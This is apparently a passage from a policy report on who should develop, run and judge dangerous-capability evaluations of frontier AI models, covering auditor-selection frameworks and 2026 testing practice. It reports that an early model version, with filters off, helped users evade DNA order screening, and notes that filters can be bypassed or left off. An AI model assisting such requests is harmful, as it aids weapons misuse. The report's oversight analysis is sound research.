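For AI, the average could be anywhere from 1.5, the same as company accounts, to 3, higher than every other regime in the table. We therefore can't use the comparison to decide who should evaluate AI in general, but it is more useful for a specific test. A weapons evaluation that involves secret information rates high on both harm and sensitivity. Even with medium ratings for the other two factors, it averages 2.5, the same as aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity.

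### From criticality to an auditor

Stein and colleagues turn the comparison into three steps.

1. Judge criticality. If it is high, the auditor should be a public body or a private one that a public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Judge efficiency. Find out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them quickly enough. A large number of audits favours private auditors, provided they don't need sensitive information.
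3. Choose an auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take part directly in evaluations that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information and need grey-box or white-box access. The evaluation team could combine officials, experts appointed by the public body and senior staff from the developer. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so there might be few enough of these evaluations for a public body to handle.

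They would leave most governance audits, security audits and black-box benchmarks to a private market under public oversight. A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, takes a similar approach, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Under the bill, CAISI would license and oversee outside organisations that audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

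Uplift trials fit this division badly. They need little more than black-box access, which favors the private market, but they are slow and expensive to check, which raises their criticality and favors a public body. A public body would satisfy both considerations by appointing an outside group, since the first step allows private auditors chosen by a public body.

### How many staff a public body needs

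Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of public auditing staff if AI remains highly critical and only a few companies dominate it. To reach this figure, they divided the number of auditing staff at US regulators of other industries by each industry's revenue, then scaled the result to $25 billion, their figure for the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. The medical device rate would mean 100 to 200 people, and the aircraft rate 600 to 900.

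Nuclear cybersecurity gave the highest figure, 1,250 to 2,000, but it comes from multiplying a staff of about 40 by 30 to 50. Where an agency's documents didn't say how many people worked on audits, the researchers often divided its staff evenly among its listed tasks. Revenue is also a poor guide to the work involved. If the industry's revenue quadrupled, the estimated number of auditors would too, even if developers released no more models.

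They also asked AI auditing experts how many people it would take to evaluate one model, and 11 replied. They estimated that if criticality is high, expert red-teaming and tests that use extensive tools or full access to the model would each take 10 to 100 people for a month. Judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20 people for a month. For 20 models a year, these three tasks add up to between about 40 and 370 full-time staff. Even the low end is far more work than outside evaluators usually do. For example, SecureBio's red-teaming of GPT-5.5 took three scientists and about 22 hours of conversation.

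In 2026 the think tank IFP estimated that CAISI needed up to $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the government's AI plan. It had about $15 million available, including a share of a loan. After IFP's allowances for computing, contracts and overheads, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people at an assumed cost of about $350,000 each. That is reasonably close to Stein and colleagues' estimate, though CAISI's work includes much more than weapons tests. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT, the British government department it belongs to. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

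### Who is capable, then who is suitable

Thurnherr and colleagues ask first which bodies are capable of developing an evaluation, and then which of those is most suitable. The abstract of their memo promises nine criteria, but the numbered lists in the section on criteria contain eight. Four concern the risk:

- the expertise it requires, and how rare that is
- the sensitivity of the information, and any need for security clearances
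- how urgently someone needs the evaluation
- how strong the developer's incentives to prevent the harm are

The other four concern the method:

- the level of access to the model
- the cost of development
- the technical skills it requires
- how easily a public body could check that the evaluation works, which depends partly on its documentation

The worked examples also include ratings for uncertainty about the risk and for how standardised the method is, but the lists have no separate entry for either.

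Expertise, clearances, access and money mostly determine which bodies can produce an effective evaluation. To choose among them, Thurnherr and colleagues ask which would do so fastest or most efficiently, and which is independent enough given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a capable body's interests differ from the public's, they also ask whether a public body would notice a faulty evaluation, and how soon.

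These questions are about developing an evaluation, and some of the answers change for running one. Access to the model matters more, since question writers can often work without it. The cost recurs with every new model instead of arising once. Whoever runs the evaluation also needs to contain whatever the model does, and may see dangerous answers that the question writers never saw.

A public body can take its time examining a finished test, but it can check a run of that test only if it has the records or can repeat the test on the same model version. The deadline for a run usually depends on the developer's release date, while people can develop tests long before they need them.

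Thurnherr and colleagues add that evaluators should sometimes test a closed model as if its developer planned to publish the weights, because the weights might leak. Testing this way would move some evaluations from outside groups to bodies with deeper access. It makes most sense for models that states would want to steal, because a state could also afford to train them further.

### Three cases and a chemical one

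Thurnherr and colleagues apply their criteria to three evaluations. The table gives their answers, and its last column extends their reasoning to who could run each test. The chemical case is an added illustration that is not from their memo.

| Evaluation | Main features | Who should develop it | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, with nearly white-box testing | Rare skills, secret information, extensive access, great possible harm | A public body, in-house | The public body, on the developer's servers |
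| Help with biological weapons from non-classified information, with uplift trials | Rare skills, little secret information, no special access, great possible harm | Outside groups with public funding; developers might also have to produce tests that others can verify | An outside group, after a public body approves the plan |
| Misuse in cyberattacks, with black-box tests | Moderately rare skills, some sensitive information, no special access, great possible harm | Same as for the uplift trials | Security firms that can contain the test |
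| Added case: help for trained chemists in planning large-scale production of a known chemical weapon, with a computer-based uplift trial | Industrial and military expertise, some secret information, a helpful-only model, great possible harm | A public body together with contracted chemists | A contractor, with cleared officials grading the sensitive parts |

The first case is the most convincing because the test needs secret knowledge and deep access, and the public would have little way of checking it. A public body with neither the knowledge nor the access would still be a suitable choice, but it would not be able to run the test.

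In the second case, the recommendation for developers conflicts with the method, because developers are supposed to produce tests that others can verify, and uplift trials are among the hardest to verify. Developers should therefore concentrate on question benchmarks and leave the trials to outside groups. Thurnherr and colleagues assumed that an uplift study would be relatively cheap to develop. This may be true of a short computer-based study, but not of a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

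The two procedures conflict in the cyber case. Thurnherr and colleagues rate the uncertainty as high and the standardisation as low, yet would consider giving developers part of the work. Under Stein and colleagues' first step, either rating would rule out an evaluator chosen by the developer, and presumably the developer itself. Outside groups that a public body selects and funds would satisfy both procedures.

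Black-box cyber tests have also become more demanding. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap evaluations can underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A small security firm may have excellent hackers but too little computing power to show what a model can do with a large budget, so a grant for cyber evaluations has to cover computing as well as salaries.

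In the chemical case, private chemists could write most of the tasks, but they may not know which production problems have caused real weapons programmes to fail. Officials could add that knowledge to the rubric and grade the parts of the plans that depend on it. IFP expects CAISSI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other agencies, such as the departments of homeland security and energy.

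This leads to joint development by a public body and contractors, an option that Thurnherr and colleagues describe but don't choose in any of their cases. A different method would change the answer. If the test covered only ordinary laboratory synthesis, an outside group could probably develop it alone, perhaps with advice on which questions to leave out. If the evaluator needed to fine-tune the model on secret data about chemical weapons, the work would belong inside government.

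Choosing an evaluator therefore requires knowing the evaluation method as well as the risk domain. In the table, the two biology entries have different evaluators, while biological uplift trials and black-box cyber tests have the same one. The domain still matters because it affects how much of the useful information is secret and how much harm a mistake could do.

### When the criteria conflict

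Neither procedure specifies how to weigh its criteria against one another. Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework is not a detailed algorithm for making every decision. An official choosing between a skilled developer and a less experienced public body can use the procedures to identify relevant considerations, but not to determine which one to choose.

One way to compare skill with independence is to estimate how each affects the chance of missing a danger. Suppose a developer's tests miss 5% of dangerous models, and its staff explain away 10% of the dangers they find. Using the earlier formula for misreporting, the overall miss rate is

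0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

A less practised public body might miss 15% but explain away only 1% of what it finds:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 15.9%

With these invented figures, the two evaluators miss dangerous models at nearly the same rate (14.5% and 15.9%), and neither comes close to the 0.8% limit from the earlier example. If both evaluated the model, their mistakes were independent, and either could trigger restrictions, together they would miss only about 2.3% of dangerous models (0.145 × 0.159). Real mistakes overlap, because evaluators read the same papers and use similar prompts, and two tests produce more false alarms than one. Still, adding a second evaluator may reduce misses more than a long search for the best one, which supports Thurnherr and colleagues' advice to fund several outside groups.

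When harm could come soon and no adequate evaluation exists, the recommended choice is the quickest body. This will often be the developer, which already has the model and the engineers. Suppose the public body finishes three months after release, and the risk is spread evenly over the model's first year. The model then goes unchecked for a quarter of the year, so the public body's effective miss rate rises from 15.9% to about 37% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.159), well above the developer's 14.5%.

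But this depends on the developer releasing the model before the public body has finished. If the developer waits, the public body's miss rate remains 15.9%, and the delay hurts the developer and its customers. Urgency is a good reason to use a less independent evaluator when a dangerous model is already in use, but a weak one when the only deadline is one that the developer set and could move. The case for waiting is stronger still for a model that anyone can download.

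The burden on developers also matters. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* presents a three-step framework for judging whether requiring an evaluation is proportionate to its burden, including computing, development work and disruption to a release. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the framework. The framework addresses whether to require an evaluation rather than who should run it, but the two decisions affect each other. An evaluation that would be too burdensome if every developer had to build its own might be reasonable if one public body built it for all of them.

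### How a body becomes capable

Asking who is capable before asking who is suitable has a serious weakness, because a developer can make other bodies incapable by refusing them access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, the institute still had its expertise but could not evaluate that model. An official who followed the two steps mechanically would then rule out the institute, possibly leaving the developer as the only candidate.

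The official should therefore first ask why a body can't run an evaluation. If the body lacks access, the government can try to negotiate access or require it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could compel developers to share access with particular evaluators. A lack of skill takes longer to fix. In the meantime, a public body can hire contractors or work alongside a developer's engineers, as long as it also trains its own staff.

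Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public institutes in countries with leading AI companies could run the most critical evaluations on behalf of institutes elsewhere. Each country would then not have to build every skill and negotiate its own access. But the other governments would have to trust the results, which is difficult when the institute running the evaluation doesn't publish its reports or when that institute's government wants its own companies to win.

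Money from developers can make a public body more capable while weakening its independence. A new British biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in resources from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If the laboratory ever evaluates those companies' models, its independence will depend partly on whether they can withdraw the resources after a bad result.

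The right division of work can also shift from public bodies to private auditors. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, health care and several areas of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidelines, so that over time private auditors could take over work that officials had done directly. The same could happen with AI tests that become routine, though it is less likely with weapons tests. IFP expects some evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, but models have beaten most new biology benchmarks within months.

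### Dividing one evaluation between bodies

Neither procedure requires one body to do everything. A public body could design a test and judge the results while the developer runs it. Nuclear cybersecurity already has a similar arrangement, in which plants' own staff help collect the evidence and public bodies judge it.

This arrangement is attractive for AI because the developer has the model and the computing power, so the public body can spend its scarcer staff time deciding what to ask and what the answers mean. The public body also doesn't have to store a helpful-only model on its own computers. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, has published guidance that would help with running the tests. It covers automated tests such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but not how evaluators should build their own.

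Having the developer run an evaluation designed by a public body works best for question benchmarks. The public body writes the questions, specifies the model version and the number of runs, and later reruns a random sample itself. It should keep some questions back so that the developer can't prepare for them. A secure enclave could hide the questions during the run, but the developer then couldn't read the transcripts and notice a flawed question.

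The division works badly when running a test takes a lot of judgement. Elicitation depends on trial and error, and IFP points out that evaluators also have to read long transcripts to see whether the model solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. A developer could follow a public body's instructions exactly and still stop looking for better prompts too soon. The public body can require a minimum effort, such as a fixed number of hours or a set of tools, but it can't specify in advance which approach will work. So it needs its own staff, or an outside group with the same access as the developer, to do that part of the test.

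The judge also needs to see the evidence behind the final score. In the chemical case, an official who saw only that participants' plans averaged 60% couldn't tell whether they had solved the hardest production problem or only described the easy steps well. The contractor would have to hand over the plans, the conversations with the model and a record of anything that went wrong.

Responsibility can also become unclear when several bodies share a test. If a dangerous model passes, the designer can blame the run, the developer can blame the questions, and the judge can say that both looked sound. To prevent this, the three could agree in writing on who checks each handover and who can stop the process. The judge should be able to return "inconclusive", and everyone should know beforehand whether the developer may release the model in that case.

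## How governments, contractors and developers divide the work in practice

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its current flagship model, on 17 November 2026. The public record of its biological testing is fairly complete. OpenAI did much of the testing itself, invited outsiders to do some of it, and made the final decision.

### The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides the biological evaluations into those that help OpenAI decide whether the model has reached its "High" threshold, those that do the same for "Critical", and those that are "informational". Outsiders contribute to the tests that OpenAI runs itself. In September, for example, one of its four tests of the "High" threshold for GPT-6 Astra used SecureBio's virology questions.

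*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory evaluations. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Private results are a good defence against memorised answers, but with only 21 independent questions, a model that is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. Results from the same laboratory may also not be fully independent.

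EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, for example to predict what an enzyme does or how bacterial viruses interact with their hosts. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy and grades its novelty separately. The third evaluation, from an outside group called Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design a two-stage check of its findings.

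SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the largest outside contribution. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, 15 weekdays into the work and four days before the release. The model scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It did equally well on a new version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, which is some evidence that it wasn't relying on clues in the original. Its scores rose slightly on human pathogens and fell on molecular biology and very specialised knowledge.

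The helpful-only version reached 78% to 107% of the published performance of the biological AI tools it tried to rebuild. It scored 69.8% on evading DNA order screening, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a sudden jump in capability.

The most important finding was that, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening test. Earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions because of their own training. Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but still helped with ways to evade screening, which a user could have applied to the dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards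 had blocked all the requests throughout, but users can sometimes get past filters, and a developer may switch them off for customers it trusts.

SecureBio noticed the change because it had tested earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5 in April. An evaluator appointed by lottery might have seen a refusal rate of 2.1% without knowing that it used to be 100%. Continuity is therefore useful, but it also means that SecureBio has worked with the same developer on four releases in eight months. A public body could rotate the lead evaluator and still keep some continuity by requiring each one to pass its tests and results to the next.

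The model scored perfectly on the same test a week later, which shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had reported. But the model might still help with a differently worded request. Testing it on new prompts that OpenAI hadn't seen would give better evidence of whether the repair was general.

The table shows who did each part of the work. The last column covers interpreting the results. The table omits the decision to release the model because OpenAI made that decision in every case.

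| Evaluation | Who developed it | Who ran it | Who interpreted the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for the "High" and "Critical" thresholds | OpenAI, with some outside questions and data | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Bio-Probe | OpenAI, from seven academics' experiments | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| EUREKA-Bench | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Simulated laboratory work | Sequitur Research | Probably Sequitur Research | Sequitur Research and OpenAI |
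| Biology questions and tasks with software tools | SecureBio | SecureBio | SecureBio, then OpenAI |
| Expert probing | SecureBio's virologists | SecureBio's virologists | SecureBio, then OpenAI |

The table includes no government bodies and no chemical tests. OpenAI's system card has a chapter on "Biological and Chemical Capabilities", but the headings for its threshold evaluations name only biology. This fits OpenAI's practice of using biological results to judge both kinds of risk.

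SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. It therefore had more independence than a contractor carrying out a developer's plan. But OpenAI chose the evaluator and supplied the model versions, and the public summary came out on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

### Anthropic's exercise with expert teams

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The company judged whether the model could help experts create novel weapons partly through an exercise in which teams of specialists worked with it for up to 16 hours. The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements.

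According to the results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. 13 of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

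The time savings would be alarming if they carried over to weapons work, but the feasibility scores suggest that the plans would fail. Graders and participants only estimated the time savings, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working without the model. The teams also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, so the exercise may have understated what a well-equipped team could do.

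Anthropic chose the threshold for novel weapons and judged that the model had not reached it. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in advance. He also wanted to know what result would have changed the verdict. An outside body could have specified that result before the exercise began, without access to the model.

The tests may also be falling behind the models. When MCNAIR reviewed the previous version, Mythos 5.1, in the autumn, the newest automated test it knew of for the novel-weapons threshold was an RNA design task from May. Anthropic had released several stronger models since May. Anthropic does use outside testers, but METR's tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 covered automated AI research rather than weapons.

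### Executive Order 14409

The US government has taken a more direct role in testing cyber capability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main terms for testing are:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. They also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
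- The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
- Developers may ask the government to assess a model while they are still developing it. They may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and work with the government to choose those partners.
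- Nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

A 30-day period contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the length the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the terms. The period also ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Ending it then is sensible for a cyber model, because partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

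The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported in September that the government had not published it. Without the published terms, outsiders can't tell which models the government has tested, how long it had to test them or whether any developer declined.

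According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding, and it puts sensitive details about models into federal systems that attackers would like to reach.

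Participation may be less voluntary than it looks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this could happen has good reason to show the government its model early. The framework could therefore work better in practice than its terms suggest, but this depends on an administration's willingness to act, which a developer can't predict from the text of the order.

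### The NSA's double role

The NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models are above it. In October, the Federation of American Scientists objected that this concentrates authority without any outside check, so nobody with the right technical skills is in a position to catch errors.

One proposal is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term work for the government under contract, as assessors. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already work with the agencies that run the benchmark, and have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final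 decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services.

This remedy addresses the technical side of the problem well. The centres could repeat some of the NSA's tests, try better elicitation and check whether the threshold makes sense, without taking classified material outside secure buildings. Their work would add time and cost, though the Federation considers the cost manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist.

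The centres are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. Going by the Gujarat experiment, the centres should be fairly good at resisting pressure from developers, who would neither choose nor pay them, but they would find it hard to contradict the NSA on something it cared about. It would help if they also sent their findings to a congressional committee.

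Combining the two roles is also less unusual than the objection implies, since the US aviation regulator does much the same for aircraft. But aviation standards are public, so manufacturers, airlines and foreign regulators can all point out mistakes. The NSA's benchmark and threshold are secret, so outsiders can't check them in this way. Much of the benefit of a second assessor would come from replacing that outside scrutiny.

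The proposal covers only cybersecurity, but it could extend to nuclear weapons with little change. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and few other organisations have people qualified to check the NNSA's tests.

### Biology and chemistry in the United States

The order's benchmark doesn't cover biology or chemistry, so a model could be excellent at planning a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking, and never become a covered frontier model.

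CAISI is the natural body to fill this gap, since its remit includes biosecurity and chemical weapons. Earlier agreements gave NIST, its parent agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISSI's main public contribution in chemistry is the DualChem benchmark, developed with Scale AI. In biology, NIST's draft guidance on uplift trials will help others run good experiments, but it is not a test of any model. CAISSI may be doing much more in private, but it has stopped publishing its reports, so readers can't tell which biological tests it runs on new models or whether a poor result has ever delayed a release. That also makes it hard to assess the fears about its reporting line to the White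 House.

The NSA, the Treasury and the homeland security department lead the design of the cyber framework, and NIST is only consulted. This makes some sense for cyber capability because the NSA has the secret knowledge and the computing power. Copying the arrangement for biology would make much less sense because most of the useful knowledge is in universities and biosecurity organisations.

The government's part in choosing users is also limited to cybersecurity. Under the order, officials help select the trusted partners that get early access to a covered model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a programme in which biomedical organisations apply to the company for the version with looser biological safeguards. Anthropic therefore both evaluates the biological danger of that version and decides who may have it. The company's threat report described working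 scientists seeking help with worrying research, so a credible affiliation doesn't guarantee that an applicant is safe.

### The White House accord and its auditors

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

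| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

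The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Oddly, companies must hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have no agreed standards to check against. They could comment on drafts in the meantime, but an auditor who helps write the standards will find it harder to criticise them later.

Auditing a company's controls is different from evaluating what its model can do. An auditor might check whether the filters are running, who can switch them off, whether staff report incidents and whether the board sees the results, while a capability evaluator tries to find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

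Two earlier cases show why audits of controls and capability tests can't replace each other. Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors' exchanges for eleven months. A competent audit could have caught this within days, but a capability test would have missed it. GPT-4 Turbo's first testers badly underestimated its ability to exploit software flaws. An auditor could have missed that danger even after confirming that the testers followed their procedure perfectly.

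Most of the accord concerns teams, controls and compliance, so its auditors will probably concentrate on those. This work suits private firms because it requires less knowledge of pathogens than a weapons test and resembles the security and governance audits that Stein and colleagues would leave to a private market under public oversight. A good audit could also make a developer's own evaluations more credible by checking that staff reported every run and didn't change a threshold after seeing the scores.

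But the accord lacks public oversight, and each company picks and pays its own auditor. The government could improve on this cheaply by approving a list of auditors and repeating a sample of their checks. The White House task force that agreed on the dates is not well suited to this job, since it was senior political appointees, including the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who met with the companies. CAISI would be a better choice if it had the staff.

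### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has more technical staff than CAISSI and a longer public record, but developers decide whether it sees a model before release. Recent system cards show what developers have asked the institute to do. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported UK AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed the institute's work under alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and under how easily people can monitor the model. Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, but the alignment chapter of the Mythos 5.2 system card again had a section on UK AISI's testing.

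None of these is a biological or chemical test, although the institute has a team for that work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described models that outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also found that novices were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus when they used a model as when they used only the internet. The institute may well have run similar tests on 2026 models and given developers the results privately.

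Private results can help a developer fix a fault before release, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's report, but they are less useful to everyone else. A public body that reports only to the developer gives up much of the advantage of being public. By contrast, SecureBio has published scores for each of the four OpenAI models it tested in 2026, so outsiders can follow the trend and question the conclusions.

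The institute also has little to bargain with. If it insisted on publishing biological results or on a longer test, a developer could decline and release the model anyway. Developers cooperate because the institute is useful to them, so it has a reason to offer the tests they want. This may partly explain its prominence in cybersecurity and alignment, where its computing power and experience with many companies' models are hard for a developer to replace. In biology, by contrast, developers can already turn to SecureBio.

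### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest legal power of the three governments. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents a company supplied aren't enough to show compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk at European level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members.

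The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI without breaking any law, but it would risk a large fine if it refused a valid request from the Commission.

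Article 92 is a poor substitute for routine testing before release. The Commission can act only on one of the two grounds, and it must state its reasons and set a period for access. It may also first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests. By the time it completes these steps, the model may have been available for months, which is too late if anyone can download it.

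Evaluations before release depend more on the Code of Practice. Developers that sign it must have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security. The Code makes two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
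- The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but it could let a safeguard failure go unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities were close to those of its predecessor, so an outside test might have seemed unnecessary. Yet SecureBio's test found that an early version of the model had almost stopped refusing one kind of dangerous request. A developer should therefore have to show both that the capabilities are similar and that the safeguards still work.

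The second exception could matter most where evaluators are scarce. A developer could probably find someone to test cyber capability, but might search in good faith and still find no qualified group available to test chemical weapons capability. The allowance for uncertainty is then the only protection. Under the decision rule from earlier, a missing evaluation should not change the estimated chance of danger, which will often be too high for release without strong safeguards.

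The Code lets developers choose their evaluators, but it requires companies that sign it to accept external involvement that would otherwise be optional. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, commits the company to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so Google decides whether to involve them unless another rule requires it. METR's template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), lists independent external assessors under post-release monitoring and has a separate heading for qualified evaluation teams. A company could follow it and still do most of its pre-release testing in-house.

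In 2025 the Commission also invited contractors to bid for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in six lots, one of them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These contractors would not depend on developers for money, or for access if the Commission uses Article 92. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for biological uplift trials, with a public body funding outside groups. But a laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success would cost more than half the budget for all six lots, so the contractors will have to rely mainly on benchmarks and computer-based studies.

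### How far practice follows the criteria

The table compares the recommendations from the previous section, and the case for government testers in nuclear weapons, with what happened in 2026.

| Evaluation | What the criteria recommend | Who visibly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Help for experts with novel or advanced biological weapons | A public body with deep access and secret knowledge | Developers, with experts they recruit |
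| Help for novices with known biological weapons | Outside groups with public funding, after a public body approves the plan | Developers, and outside groups that developers invite |
| Chemical weapons | A public body together with contracted chemists | CAISSI and Scale AI for one benchmark; little on individual models |
| Nuclear weapons | Government weapons laboratories | The NNSA with Anthropic, until at least February 2025 |
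| Cyberattack | Outside groups with public funding | The NSA, UK AISI, developers and private firms |

Nuclear testing followed the criteria most closely while it lasted, because only the government could do it. Testing for advanced biological weapons departs from them the most, because developers both run the main tests and judge the results in the area where a mistake could do the most harm. Governments are most directly involved in testing cyber capability, although private firms have many of the necessary skills.

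Urgency partly explains why governments started with cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity but not in biology, and AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Governments must also defend their own networks and may want to use the models' cyber capabilities themselves. Starting there was reasonable, but the case for putting cybersecurity ahead of biology is weaker now that Anthropic cannot confidently say how far its models are from helping experts to make novel weapons.

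Public bodies could do more of the biological evaluation work without taking it over. CAISI or UK AISI could approve the scoring rules and danger threshold for an exercise like Anthropic's before it starts, then send one or two cleared scientists to read the teams' reports. That would take a few people a few weeks. Replacing SecureBio's tests with government ones would cost far more for much less benefit, because SecureBio already has the skills and publishes what it finds. It would be more useful for a public body to pay SecureBio and guarantee its access, so that OpenAI no longer decides whether to invite it back.
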